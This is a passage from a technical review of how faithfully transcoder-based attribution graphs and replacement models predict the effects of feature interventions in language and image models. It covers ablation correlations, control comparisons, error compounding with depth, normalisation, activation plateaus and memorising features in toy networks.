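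The set-up also affects the correlation. For a source at layer $i$, Ameisen and colleagues clamped layers $i$ to $i+2$, a choice they call arbitrary. Any target that reads the stream inside that range, or immediately after it, receives a change the experimenter imposed, so direct effects on these targets agree almost automatically, which should raise the correlation. But influence also includes paths to these targets through MLPs that the clamp prevents from reacting, which should lower it. Reporting targets above the range separately, and leaving out direct edges, would measure knock-on effects better. It would also help to know how well simple predictors, such as the number of layers between two features, do on the same pairs. Ameisen and colleagues give such baselines only for effects on the output.

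Finally, the test covers only features in the graph. If an ablation activates a previously inactive feature, the correlation reflects this only through that feature's effects on the features in the graph.

### The same kind of test on an image model

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) applied circuit tracing to FLUX.1[schnell], an open image generator that turns random noise into a picture in four denoising steps. The model is a transformer whose earlier blocks process image patches and prompt words in separate streams, which exchange information through attention. They trained per-layer transcoders for both streams in 16 of these blocks. Each of their graphs explains one target feature at one denoising step rather than a next token.

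They tested the graphs of 86 target features, 51 in the image stream and 35 in the text stream. In each graph they took the 30 features with the most influence on other features, ablated them one at a time in the original model, and measured the change in preactivation of the other 29. This gives 870 ordered pairs per graph, from which they dropped those where both the influence and the effect were practically zero. The table shows how well influence predicted the size of the change:

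| Target's stream | Graphs | Mean Spearman | Range of Spearman | Mean Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 51 | 0.68 | 0.35 to 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Text | 35 | 0.55 | 0.32 to 0.73 | 0.74 |

The Pearson correlation, computed here on raw values, depends heavily on the few strongest pairs, and influence predicts their effects well. The Spearman correlation gives weaker pairs equal weight, and weaker pairs with the same influence can differ tenfold or more in actual effect. A strong connection in one of these graphs is therefore much more reliable than the ranking of weak ones.

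The text graphs rank ablation effects less well than the image graphs, which is a little surprising because the text graphs are more complete. Features account for 84% of what the text graphs are meant to explain, compared with 46% for the image graphs, where error terms make up much of the rest. Evidently, a graph can leave little to error terms without being especially good at predicting the effects of interventions.

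Mazur and colleagues call the image result comparable to the 0.72 from Ameisen and colleagues, but note that the tests are not identical. The tests differ considerably, since Mazur and colleagues preselect influential features, let attention patterns change, and do not divide each effect by the size of the target's activation. Omitting that division probably lowers their correlations somewhat, because influence is a share of the target's input and a raw change is not. They also point out that the 86 targets came from their case studies and are not an independent sample, although nobody hand-picked the pairs within each graph.

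The median Spearman correlation for image targets was 0.69 on the first model, compared with 0.64 and 0.57 on two other image generators, FLUX.1[dev] and SD3.5-medium. Tripling the computing budget for building the graphs raised the correlation only slightly, from 0.658 to 0.691 on 30 targets, and doubled the size of the pruned graphs.

They ablate features in the original model because, they argue, the same experiment in the local replacement model would agree with the graph by definition, since the graph comes from that model. The original is the right place for the main test, but "by definition" is a bit strong. The local replacement model is linear only while the same features stay active, and influence discards signs, so the agreement would not be perfect. Running the ablations in both models would therefore be useful. The correlation in the replacement model would show how much accuracy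 is lost by summarising the graph as influence scores, and any further drop in the original would come from differences between the two models.

### Grouped features and strong interventions

Most published checks of attribution graphs are much coarser than these correlations. Ameisen and colleagues usually perturb a supernode, a hand-made group of features with similar roles, and check whether other groups and the output change in the expected direction. On the acronym prompt, they set every feature in a group to the negative of its original activation. Suppressing the features for each word of the name weakened the features for the matching initial, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the group that promotes "DA".

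One of these tests used the prompt "calc: 36+59=" on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which has the same tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from 6 + 6, and Ameisen and colleagues caution against reading too much into the exact numbers.

Grouping features makes sense when several have the same function, since removing one of them may have little effect. But a successful test then supports the group as a whole, not the individual edges in the graph. A group could pass even if some of its features had no effect or the wrong effect.

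For each group, Ameisen and colleagues try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect. Trying several ranges helps because a badly placed clamp can hide a real effect, as in the P, Q and R example. But reporting only the largest effect also makes the test easier to pass by chance, so a fair control would run the same search on random features.

The other choice is the strength of the intervention. Ameisen and colleagues say that setting features to zero often isn't enough to change the model's output meaningfully, so they clamp them to negative multiples of their original values. Multiplying an activation by $M$ changes what the feature writes by $M - 1$ times its original contribution. Setting $M = 0$ therefore removes the contribution once, $M = -1$ removes it twice, and $M = -5$ removes it six times. On the acronym prompt, suppressing a one-feature group had a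 clear effect at $M = -5$. They suspect that stronger interventions are necessary because their perturbations capture the real mechanisms incompletely. That may be true, but negative values also put features in states that ordinary text never produces. They call this kind of validation "very coarse".

Work on open models uses similar strengths. Hanna and colleagues asked Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Using constrained patching over layers 16 to 21, they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and added California features at 10 times their activation on a matching prompt about Oakland. The top answer changed from Austin, at 44%, to Sacramento, at 30%. This is evidence that the model represents the state as an intermediate step, but interventions this strong cannot show how much that step contributes to the normal answer.

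Mazur and colleagues use even more extreme multipliers, between −15 and −80, in most of their case studies. One of those studies tests a negative edge, which an unsigned correlation misses. On prompts about dogs, their graph contained a text feature that seemed to inhibit the cat features. Suppressing the dog features alone turned the dog into a cat in 1 of 36 images, and inverting the inhibiting feature alone never did. Doing both turned the dog into a cat in 36% of images, as judged by annotators who did not know which intervention had been applied. The intervention strengths differed between these conditions, so the experiment does not isolate the inhibiting feature's contribution.

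### Comparisons with control features

Strongly perturbing a group of features will often change the output whether or not the graph is right, so a test should compare features chosen from the graph with features chosen another way. Mazur and colleagues did this with prompts for objects in unusual colours, such as a white stop sign, which the image model tends to paint red. They suppressed one feature for redness together with three others. The requested colour appeared in 82% of images when the three came from the attribution graph, and in 77% when they were chosen without the graph, because they tend to be active at the same time as the redness feature. This difference was not statistically significant, but the graph-based choice destroyed the object less often, in 14% of images compared with 22%.

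Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, ran a much larger comparison, with 44,596 interventions on Gemma-2 2B and an open CLT. Their method automatically groups features by their activity on a few related prompts. They then suppress the groups for one entity, amplify those for another, and check whether the model gives the second entity's answer. One control uses random features, with the same number in each layer, and another uses the features with the most influence in the graph, regardless of what they represent.

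| Question | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a character's book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a product's company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

These are best-case rates, because for each pair Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of labelled groups and searched for a strength that worked. They also searched over strengths for the controls, and the gaps on the first two questions are far too large for the extra attempts to explain. The most influential features failed even though influence predicts the size of ablation effects well. Influence measures how much a feature matters, but many influential features on these prompts probably do the same thing for every entity, such as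 promoting capital cities in general, so swapping them would not change which capital the model names.

In three of the four domains, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did. Suppressing the original answer is therefore poor evidence for a graph, though many case studies rely on it. Redirecting the model to a particular new answer is much less likely to happen by chance.

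Most of the successful swaps used amplification strengths near 2.4 or 6.9, well below the default of 20. Weaker amplification could leave the original answer in place, and stronger amplification could disrupt the text altogether. These strengths are hard to compare with those from constrained patching. Birardi and Paulo add a feature's scaled decoder vectors to the residual stream at the downstream layers, and if the MLPs there run freely, as their description suggests, this procedure can count an effect twice. They also leave attention free to change. Their experiments are therefore a good test of whether the groups have the right meaning, but they can't reliably show whether an edge has the right size.

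Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, come closest to testing a knock-on effect by itself. They studied Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should continue with "an" because the word after that is "accountant". In the graphs, features for accountants excite features that raise the probability of "an", forming a chain like the one from P through Q to R.

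They selected the features for the planned word with a fixed rule rather than by hand. They set these features to zero where a model chose the right article and multiplied them by five where it chose the wrong one. When the right article was "an", zeroing lowered its probability and multiplying raised it substantially. Neither had much effect when the right article was "a", which is more common. The multiplication result is more convincing because multiplying random features did not help, while zeroing random features occasionally did harm too.

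An accountant feature could raise "an" directly if its decoder vector pointed in the right direction. To rule this out, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions while holding all the model's other features fixed, so that only direct effects on the output remained. Zeroing then did less harm, and multiplying hurt as often as it helped. Most of the original effect must therefore have passed through other features, as the graphs imply. The experiment does not show that it passed through the particular features that promote "an", because it froze all the other features at once. Freezing only the features that promote "an" would test that.

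## How agreement falls with depth and with the size of the perturbation

Tests of single connections cover only features that appear in a graph. Ameisen and colleagues also compared the complete internal states of their 18-layer model and its local replacement model under perturbations, some of them unlike anything in ordinary text. They call this comparison an imperfect gauge of the replacement model's quality, and it makes the replacement model look much worse than the correlations for single connections do.

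### Agreement at each depth

One layer after the intervention, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised error about 0.4. Across other starting layers and kinds of perturbation, the cosine at this depth was roughly 0.6 to 0.8 for the 10-million-feature CLT, so the main figure comes from the better end of the range. Cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 correspond to angles of 37 and 53 degrees between the two responses. At a cosine of 0.6, the normalised error is at least 0.64, whatever the length of the replacement's response.

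Some of this early agreement may be automatic, because the residual stream carries the disturbance itself forward in both models. Later layers are more informative, because the changes each model computes in reaction to the disturbance should make up more of its response there.

Ameisen and colleagues found that the replacement model's predictions were reasonably good a few layers after a perturbation but much worse many layers after it, as discrepancies compounded. The direction of its response gets worse gradually and remains significantly correlated with the direction of the original model's response. The length of its response can be badly wrong, which they call "catastrophically detrimental".

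The contrast between direction and length is partly built into the measures. Two unrelated vectors in a space with many dimensions usually have a cosine near 0, so a replacement model whose response is unrelated to the original's will usually score about 0. The normalised error, however, can grow without limit. If each layer of the replacement model amplifies a disturbance 10% more than the original does, its response is 2.6 times as long as the original's after ten layers. The error is then about 2.5, even if the cosine is 1.

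Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with 300,000 to 10 million features on this model. Agreement in direction was about the same at every size, though slightly lower for the largest when the perturbation came from an upstream feature. Agreement in length was worse for larger dictionaries, even though reconstruction error and top-token match both improve with size.

Per-layer transcoders (PLTs) matched the direction of the network's changes about as well as cross-layer ones. The PLT replacement model had lower normalised error one layer after the intervention, but errors then grew slightly faster in the largest PLT models, so the advantage did not last. The error comparison uses the layer-5 perturbations described earlier, which Ameisen and colleagues rescaled so that layer 6 always changed by the same proportion.

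### How a small mismatch grows

A short derivation shows why errors build up. Take a perturbation small enough for each MLP to respond linearly, and let the matrix $J_M$ give the change in the original MLP's output for a given change in its input. Let $J_R$ do the same for the transcoder that replaces it. Both matrices differ from layer to layer. Leave out attention, which with frozen patterns adds the same linear map to both models, apart from differences in normalisation. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so the responses develop as

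$$\Delta^{\ell+1} = (I + J_M)\,\Delta^{\ell}, \qquad \hat{\Delta}^{\ell+1} = (I + J_R)\,\hat{\Delta}^{\ell}.$$

Write $g^{\ell} = \hat{\Delta}^{\ell} - \Delta^{\ell}$ for the gap between them. Replacing $\hat{\Delta}^{\ell}$ by $\Delta^{\ell} + g^{\ell}$ and subtracting gives

$$g^{\ell+1} = (I + J_R)\,g^{\ell} + (J_R - J_M)\,\Delta^{\ell}.$$

The term with $g^{\ell}$ is an inherited gap. The residual stream carries the existing discrepancy forward, and the next transcoder processes it like any other part of its input. The term with $\Delta^{\ell}$ is a new gap, which arises because the transcoder responds differently from the MLP to the same change. A perfect transcoder at one layer makes the new gap zero there but leaves the inherited one. The inherited gap shrinks only if the outputs of the replacement model's layers counteract it.

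Suppose, using invented numbers, that the stream has two directions, a and b, and the perturbation is 1 unit along a. Each MLP in the original adds half of what is already in the stream along each direction. Each transcoder adds 0.6 instead of 0.5, and also writes 0.4 units along b for every unit along a. After one layer the original's response is (1.5, 0) and the replacement's is (1.6, 0.4), so the gap is (0.1, 0.4). After the second layer the gap is (0.31, 1.28), of which (0.16, 0.68) is inherited from the first layer's gap and (0.15, 0.60) is new error from the second transcoder. By the third layer about 70% of the gap is inherited.

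| Layers after perturbation | Original's response | Replacement's response | Cosine | Length ratio | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.50, 0) | (1.60, 0.40) | 0.97 | 1.10 | 0.08 |
| 2 | (2.25, 0) | (2.56, 1.28) | 0.89 | 1.27 | 0.34 |
| 3 | (3.38, 0) | (4.10, 3.07) | 0.80 | 1.52 | 0.87 |
| 4 | (5.06, 0) | (6.55, 6.55) | 0.71 | 1.83 | 1.76 |

Agreement gets steadily worse with depth, even though the transcoders are equally good at every layer. After four layers, the error is higher than for a model that does not respond to the perturbation at all, although the cosine of 0.71 still looks fairly good. The real curves may have different values, but they follow the same general pattern.

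The recurrence describes a PLT. In a CLT, the output that stands in for one MLP depends on features at several layers, so the replacement's response becomes

$$\hat{\Delta}^{\ell+1} = \hat{\Delta}^{\ell} + \sum_{k \le \ell} J_R^{k \to \ell}\, \hat{\Delta}^{k},$$

where $J_R^{k \to \ell}$ gives the effect of a change in the stream at layer $k$ on what the layer-$k$ features write at layer $\ell$. Part of the output therefore comes from earlier points in the stream, where the gap has had less time to grow. Ameisen and colleagues suggest much the same reason for the slower build-up in CLTs: features that write directly to distant layers make the paths through the replacement model shorter. On one prompt that asks for an analogy between capitals, the average path from input to output had a length of 2.3 in the CLT graph and 3.7 in the PLT graph.

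The same design could also explain why CLTs had a higher error one layer after the intervention. A perturbation at layer 5 does not affect features below layer 5, so what they write to layer 6 stays constant. If they supply half of the CLT's output at layer 6, that half cannot change, whereas the original MLP and a PLT both compute their entire output from the perturbed stream. On this account, CLTs would start with a larger new gap, but less of it would carry over to later layers.

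Experiments on image models suggest similar compounding without any deliberate perturbation. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) replaced MLPs in ViT-B/32, an image transformer. Both kinds of transcoder stayed close to the original's accuracy when they replaced only late layers, but performance fell when they replaced every layer for all image tokens. Each transcoder's reconstruction error disturbs the input to later layers, so the gap inherited from earlier layers would grow as it does after a perturbation. But the paper attributes the drop to the difficulty of replacing early layers, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations because replacing every layer adds both early layers and extra depth.

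### Missing normalisation and the length of the response

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation denominators are why lengths go wrong so much faster than directions. A simple case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the clean stream has length 1 and someone adds a vector of length $s$ at right angles to it. The stream's new length is $\sqrt{1+s^2}$. The original rescales it to length 1, so the input that the next part receives changes by

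$$\sqrt{2 - \frac{2}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}}.$$

The input changes by $s$ in the replacement model, where the denominator is frozen. The table compares these two changes before the output of any MLP or transcoder has changed.

| Length of perturbation, $s$ | Change in original's input | Change in replacement's input | Cosine | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
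| 3 | 1.17 | 3.00 | 0.81 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 10.00 | 0.74 | 45 |

This looks very much like the pattern in the experiment. For a perturbation ten times as long as the stream, the error is very large, but the cosine is still 0.74. The original model's change cannot exceed $\sqrt{2}$ for perturbations at right angles to the stream, or 2 for any perturbation, because the rescaled vector always has length 1. The replacement model's change has no upper limit and can grow from layer to layer, because a longer response gives the next layer a larger input, which can make its features write more and lengthen the response further.

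Normalisation causes a mismatch between the original and the replacement when a perturbation points along the stream, however small the perturbation is. Lengthening the stream by 1% without changing its direction does not change the rescaled input in the original, but it increases the replacement's input by 1%.

In many models, including the 18-layer one, the stream's norm grows exponentially from layer to layer, which makes the missing denominators more important. One proposed explanation for the growth is that a later layer can suppress old information by writing new information at a larger scale. This increases the denominator, so the old information makes up less of what the next layer reads. Information that has to persist must be amplified repeatedly. If a perturbation changes how strongly some layer writes, the original's denominators adjust everything that later layers read, but the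 replacement's do not.

The suspicion is plausible, but normalisation cannot be the whole explanation, because the denominators are frozen in the same way for every dictionary size, and length agreement still got worse as dictionaries grew. Something in the transcoders must also differ, though the frozen denominators may magnify it.

An experimenter could also reduce the mismatch by choosing perturbations that keep the activation vector's norm constant. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) does this by rotating the vector towards a chosen direction. In a response test, this rotation would leave the first normalization denominator after it unchanged, so both models would rescale the perturbed stream in the same way at that point. The denominators could still diverge at later layers, once the responses change the stream's norm.

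### Thresholds and unfamiliar inputs

The local replacement model is exactly linear as long as no feature crosses its threshold, so doubling a perturbation doubles the response, and reversing the perturbation reverses the response. When a feature does cross its threshold, its activation jumps. For example, a feature with a threshold of 2 and a preactivation of 1.9 is inactive. Raising the preactivation by 0.05 leaves it inactive, but raising it by 0.2 takes its activation from 0 to 2.1. Likewise, an active feature that drops just below its threshold loses its entire output. Larger perturbations cause more of these crossings.

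Threshold crossings could account for the effect of dictionary size. In the 18-layer model, the number of active features per token was roughly the same for all dictionaries, with 88 in the largest. So almost all of the extra features in a larger dictionary are inactive on any given token. If a perturbation switched on one inactive feature in 100,000, it would add 3 active features to the smallest CLT and about 100 to the largest, more than doubling the number active there. The fraction probably differs between dictionaries, because training adjusts the thresholds. Counting the newly active features in each dictionary would be a simple check on this explanation.

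A large perturbation also moves the transcoder's inputs away from its training data, and CLTs can fail almost completely on unfamiliar inputs. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. Error terms make up for what the CLT misses in an attribution graph for a new prompt, but in a response test they keep their values from the clean run, so any additional failure caused by the perturbation appears as disagreement.

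*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) distinguishes between harmless and harmful departures from a network's usual activations. A departure can be harmless if it lies along directions that later computation ignores, but others can activate pathways the network does not normally use, even though its behaviour may still appear to confirm the researcher's hypothesis.

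A perturbation that is harmless in one model may be harmful in the other. Suppose the original's MLP is insensitive to some direction in the residual stream, and clean activations hardly vary along it. Training then does little to make the transcoder's encoder vectors insensitive to that direction too. A perturbation along it would have no effect on the original's MLP but could activate features in the replacement. Random perturbations are especially likely to cause this mismatch, because a random vector usually has a component along directions in which activations on text vary little.

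How agreement changes with perturbation size is mostly unknown, and a literature search found no published curve of one against the other. The rescaling makes the PLT comparison fair at a single relative size, but a transcoder that does well at that size could do badly at others. In the limit of very small perturbations, comparing responses amounts to comparing Jacobians, which Shabalin and Piotrowski measured for Gemma transcoders. There is almost no data for the wide range of sizes between that limit and the large interventions in case studies.

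More recent evaluations often use only undisturbed inputs. Mazur and colleagues replaced all 32 MLPs in their image generator with transcoders and compared the final latents, the numbers that a decoder turns into a picture, on 512 prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports top-token agreement and KL divergence for replacement models of four sizes. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, matched its original on 98.7% of tokens, and the paper concludes from this that poor transcoders do not explain why one kind of circuit did not appear at that scale. This agreement is good evidence that the transcoders preserve the output on those prompts, but weaker evidence about circuits.

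### Plateaus in the original model

The replacement model behaves oddly under large perturbations, but the original model's response is unusual too. In 2024 several groups found that a transformer's output barely changes under some perturbations until they reach a certain size, and then changes quickly. Researchers call the range where the output barely changes an activation plateau.

*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) moved the residual stream after the first layer step by step from its value on one prompt to its value on another. The output stayed almost the same within a stable region and then changed sharply at the boundary. Models with random weights had no stable regions. In trained models, the boundaries got sharper with more training and larger model size, and they appeared to separate prompts with different meanings.

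Moving between two prompts usually crossed only one boundary, even though hundreds or thousands of the network's gates changed sign on the way. The output must therefore be flat because these many small nonlinear changes have little combined effect, not because the network is linear there. This might be hard to reproduce with a sparse transcoder, because it has only a few dozen active features, so far fewer changes could cancel out, and each feature that crosses its threshold adds or removes a sizeable vector.

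Plateaus also depend on where the perturbation starts. GPT-2 responds differently when the same disturbance is applied to a real activation and to a random vector. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations out of sparse autoencoder features and tested how sensitive the model was to perturbing them. The artificial activations behaved much like real ones only when the choice of features took into account how many are normally active and how similar their directions are. Stability seems to depend on which features occur together, which is a further reason for caution about interventions that change one feature without changing those that usually occur with it.

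Length alone is also a poor measure of how severe a perturbation is. The same paper describes earlier work by Gurnee, who replaced an early-layer activation in GPT-2 with its sparse autoencoder reconstruction. This changed the next-token probabilities more than substituting a random vector at the same distance from the original activation. Lee (2024) later found flaws in the random baselines used in related experiments, proposed a better one, and reported that the effect of the reconstruction errors no longer seemed pathologically high. A plot of response agreement against perturbation size would therefore need a separate curve for each kind of direction.

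The paper on synthetic activations also cites a finding by Lindsey that ablating a sparse autoencoder feature had a significantly larger effect on the model's performance than doubling it. Both interventions change the feature's output by the same amount in opposite directions, so the local replacement model would respond with equal and opposite changes unless a downstream feature crossed its threshold. The asymmetry suggests that the original model does not respond this way, although some of it could arise when the model converts logits into probabilities.

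Plateaus make it hard to guess the shape of an agreement curve. In the invented example below, the original network has a plateau that ends somewhere between perturbation lengths 2 and 4. Two replacement models respond in exactly the right direction, but the size of their response is proportional to the size of the perturbation, with a slope of 0.1 for one model and 1 for the other.

| Length of perturbation | Length of original's response | Error with slope 0.1 | Error with slope 1 |
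|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 81 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 81 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

The replacement with the gentle slope matches the network exactly inside the plateau but misses the jump. The one with the steep slope is very inaccurate for small perturbations and fairly accurate for large ones. Agreement therefore does not have to fall as perturbations get bigger, and which model ranks higher in a test at one size depends on the size chosen. The cosine is 1 in every case, so distinguishing the two models requires a measure that includes length.

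### Self-repair and depth

Plateaus may result from error correction, in which later layers remove part of a disturbance. Ameisen and colleagues mention a related possibility for ablations, in which components that were inactive in the clean run switch on and dampen the effect. Such self-repair would make disagreement grow with depth even if the replacement model's only error were failing to copy it.

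Suppose each MLP in the original cancels half of a disturbance, while the transcoders do not react to it. Over three layers, the original's response shrinks from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, while the replacement's stays at 1. The cosine between the two responses is 1 throughout, but the normalised error is 1 after one layer, 9 after two and 49 after three. The gap between the responses grows only from 0.5 to 0.875. Most of the increase in the error comes from dividing by the squared length of the original's shrinking response.

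Some evidence suggests that the original model's insensitivity increases with depth. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* reports that earlier work from 2025 found more pronounced plateaus when the perturbed and measured layers were further apart. The paper's own experiments measure the distance between the perturbed and unperturbed residual streams at a late layer, but not the last, which is known to behave atypically. Part of the decline that Ameisen and colleagues found could therefore come from repair in the original model that their CLT had little opportunity to learn, because it was trained on clean activations, which contain few examples of the disturbances that such repair would remove.

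This would be a different problem from noisy transcoders. Training larger dictionaries on clean activations would not obviously fix it, but training on perturbed activations might. Plotting the absolute lengths of both responses at each layer would help separate the two cases. If the original's response shrinks while the replacement's stays level, the replacement is missing the repair. If the original's response stays level while the replacement's grows, the replacement is amplifying too much.

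Normalisation can act as a form of self-repair. For example, a stream with components 3 and 4 along two perpendicular directions has length 5, so rescaling it to length 1 makes the second component 0.8. Removing the first component reduces the stream's length to 4, and the second component becomes 1 after rescaling. In the original model, normalisation therefore strengthens the remaining component by 25% without any MLP or attention head reacting. The replacement model still gives 0.8 because its denominator is frozen at 5.

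Attention heads could also compensate for a perturbation by attending to other positions, but the test excludes this by freezing attention patterns in both models. In ordinary use, the original model's attention can change, so its agreement with the local replacement model could be lower than the published scores.

### Why steering experiments still succeed

The decline with depth is hard to reconcile with the many case studies in which suppressing or adding features had roughly the predicted effect. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect a combination of factors. The design of the case studies suggests several possible ones.

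In a case study, the experimenter runs the original model. The transcoder supplies the vector to add or remove, and the original model's own layers compute everything that follows, so the replacement model's compounding errors do not affect the result. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a similar point about the experiment in which changing the state features led a model to answer "Sacramento". The features belong to the transcoder, but the answer comes from the original model, so a bad transcoder would tend to predict effects that fail to appear. The check is therefore somewhat independent of the replacement model. A successful case study also does not contradict a poor score for whole states, because the replacement model never has to compute a distant response.

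Case studies also examine only a few features, whereas the whole-state test counts errors in every direction equally. Suppose the original responds to a perturbation with a change of 1 along a single direction that matters, such as one representing basketball. The replacement model predicts this change exactly but adds an error of 0.1 along each of 100 other directions. Those errors have a combined length of 1, so the cosine is only 0.71 and the normalised error is 1. A researcher who checks only the basketball feature would find a perfect prediction.

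Grouping helps in the same way. If six features in a group all push their target in the same direction, their intended effects add up to six times the effect of one. Independent errors add up to only about 2.4 times the error of one, because they partly cancel. The improvement would be smaller if the features had similar errors, which seems likely when the researcher grouped them because they were similar.

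Predictions also often have to hold over only a short distance. When constrained patching uses an intervention layer near the output, only a few layers remain, and Ameisen and colleagues found reasonable agreement over that range.

Most case studies need only the correct sign or the correct top token, and a response can have the right sign even when it is three times too large. By intervening strongly on groups of features, a researcher can often change the model's answer without knowing how large the effect of each step should be. Exact predictions are much harder, as the unexpected last digit in one of the addition tests showed. Ameisen and colleagues would ideally like to predict how perturbing any feature at any layer affects any other feature, which also requires getting the magnitudes of the responses right.

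## Errors that reconstruction scores do not show

Comparing whole states shows how far a replacement model's responses are from the original's, but not what the transcoders got wrong. Such errors are hard to identify in a language model because nobody knows the true mechanism. Researchers do know the mechanism of a network small enough to design by hand, so they can train a transcoder on one and check whether it makes mistakes despite a good reconstruction score.

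### A feature that memorises one input

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, used a layer that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs. It needs two neurons per input:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i),$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. In the training data, each input is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. On this data, the transcoders easily found the right solution, with a separate feature for each neuron.

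Olah then added many copies of a single data point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, until they made up 5% of the data. The transcoder now learned an additional feature, which contributes

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output. It detects $p$ and writes $p$. The features for the first three inputs also changed, so that they no longer activated on $p$. The original network treats $p$ like any other input, so the transcoder had memorised something that the network had not. Olah calls the note informal and its claims low-confidence, but this example is simple enough to check by hand.

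The following calculations are not in the note, which does not measure responses to perturbations. With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the dot product $p \cdot x$ at $p$ is 3, the feature's activation is 1, and the output is exactly $p$, so the reconstruction error is zero. If the first input is lowered by 0.1, the original's first output falls by 0.1 and its other outputs do not change. In the transcoder, the dot product falls to 2.9 and the activation to 0.9, so all three outputs fall by 0.1. The table adds two other perturbations, on the assumption that the transcoder's remaining features stay off.

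| Change to the input $p$ | Original's response | Transcoder's response | Cosine | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input down by 0.1 | (−0.1, 0, 0) | (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | 0.58 | 2 |
| First three inputs down by 0.1 | (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | (−0.3, −0.3, −0.3) | 1 | 4 |
| First down by 0.1, second up by 0.1 | (−0.1, 0.1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | undefined | 1 |

This transcoder's output at $p$ is perfect, but its error in every row is at least 1, the error of a transcoder that ignored its input. An attribution graph for $p$ would be wrong in the same way. It would show one feature receiving equal contributions from all three inputs and contributing to all three outputs, which implies that the second output depends on the first input, though in the original it does not.

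The size of the error depends on how narrowly the feature detects $p$. With $\lambda = 5$ and $b = 14$, the feature still gives exactly $p$ at $p$, but it needs a much closer match to activate. Lowering the first input by 0.1 halves the feature's activation. The cosine is still 0.58, but the normalised error rises from 2 to 66. A narrow detector helps sparsity because it seldom activates on other inputs, but it exaggerates small changes near the memorised point.

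The feature would barely affect reconstruction scores on ordinary data. With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, it activates only if the first three inputs add up to more than 2. If each input is nonzero a tenth of the time, this happens in about one of every 48,000 random samples.

### When transcoders memorise

A transcoder invents such a feature only if its training data contains a repeated point and its training penalises active features. Olah varied how often the point was repeated and how strong the penalty was, and found that the product of the two controls whether memorising features form.

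A rough count of active features suggests why. The correct solution needs three active features at $p$, one for each nonzero input, while the memorising solution needs only one, so it saves two each time $p$ appears. If $p$ makes up 5% of the data, the average saving is 0.1 active features per input. This lowers the penalty term of the training loss in proportion to the penalty's strength, so there is no benefit without a penalty and almost none if $p$ is not repeated.

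Real training text contains plenty of repetition, such as stock phrases, licences and common pairs of words. Language models memorise some of it, and where they do, a memorising feature in the replacement model describes the original model correctly. But we can't tell from the feature's label or reconstruction score whether the original model memorised the text too.

Transcoder features for two-word phrases may be an example. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that detect 1,500 such phrases. For 76% of the phrases, the best transcoder feature responded to the phrase itself in the text that activated the feature most. For MLP neurons, the figure was close to zero. They are unsure whether the original model really represents such features. Olah's argument predicts that a transcoder will invent features for inputs like frequent phrases. But the model could also detect a phrase with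 many neurons acting together, in which case the transcoder feature would be a fair summary of those neurons.

They also trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, identical except for their random starting weights. In the widest pair, with a million features each, only about 22,000 features had a close match in the other transcoder, and these produced 14% of all activations. The two transcoders presumably reconstruct about equally well, so reconstruction scores can't be used to choose between their features. Both could still be right, because different features can add up to the same function. Perturbing both transcoders in the same way would show whether these features do.

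A single-layer transcoder can only go wrong to a limited extent. Olah compares it to a sorting program that must match another program's memory after every step, which probably forces it to use the same algorithm. A set of per-layer transcoders is similarly constrained, because each one must get from an MLP's true input to its true output in one step. A CLT must also match every MLP's output, but it can produce a late output from features that read a much earlier layer.

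### Collapsed chains

This freedom is why researchers use CLTs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length 7 in the PLT graph made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. In the CLT graph, features in layer 1 replaced them all.

The shorter graph is much easier to read because the reader doesn't have to recognize that several features in a row mean the same thing and group them by hand. It also reduces the risk of chain-breaking, which happens when the dictionary lacks one feature in a long chain and the reader can't trace the path back any further. A graph with fewer steps has fewer places where this can happen.

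The collapsed CLT graph does not show an interaction that is visible in the PLT graph. In the PLT graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other through later layers. Ameisen and colleagues say that the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful here to the extent that the original model contains the same loop. They do not establish that it does, since the loop was found in the PLT, which is also a replacement model.

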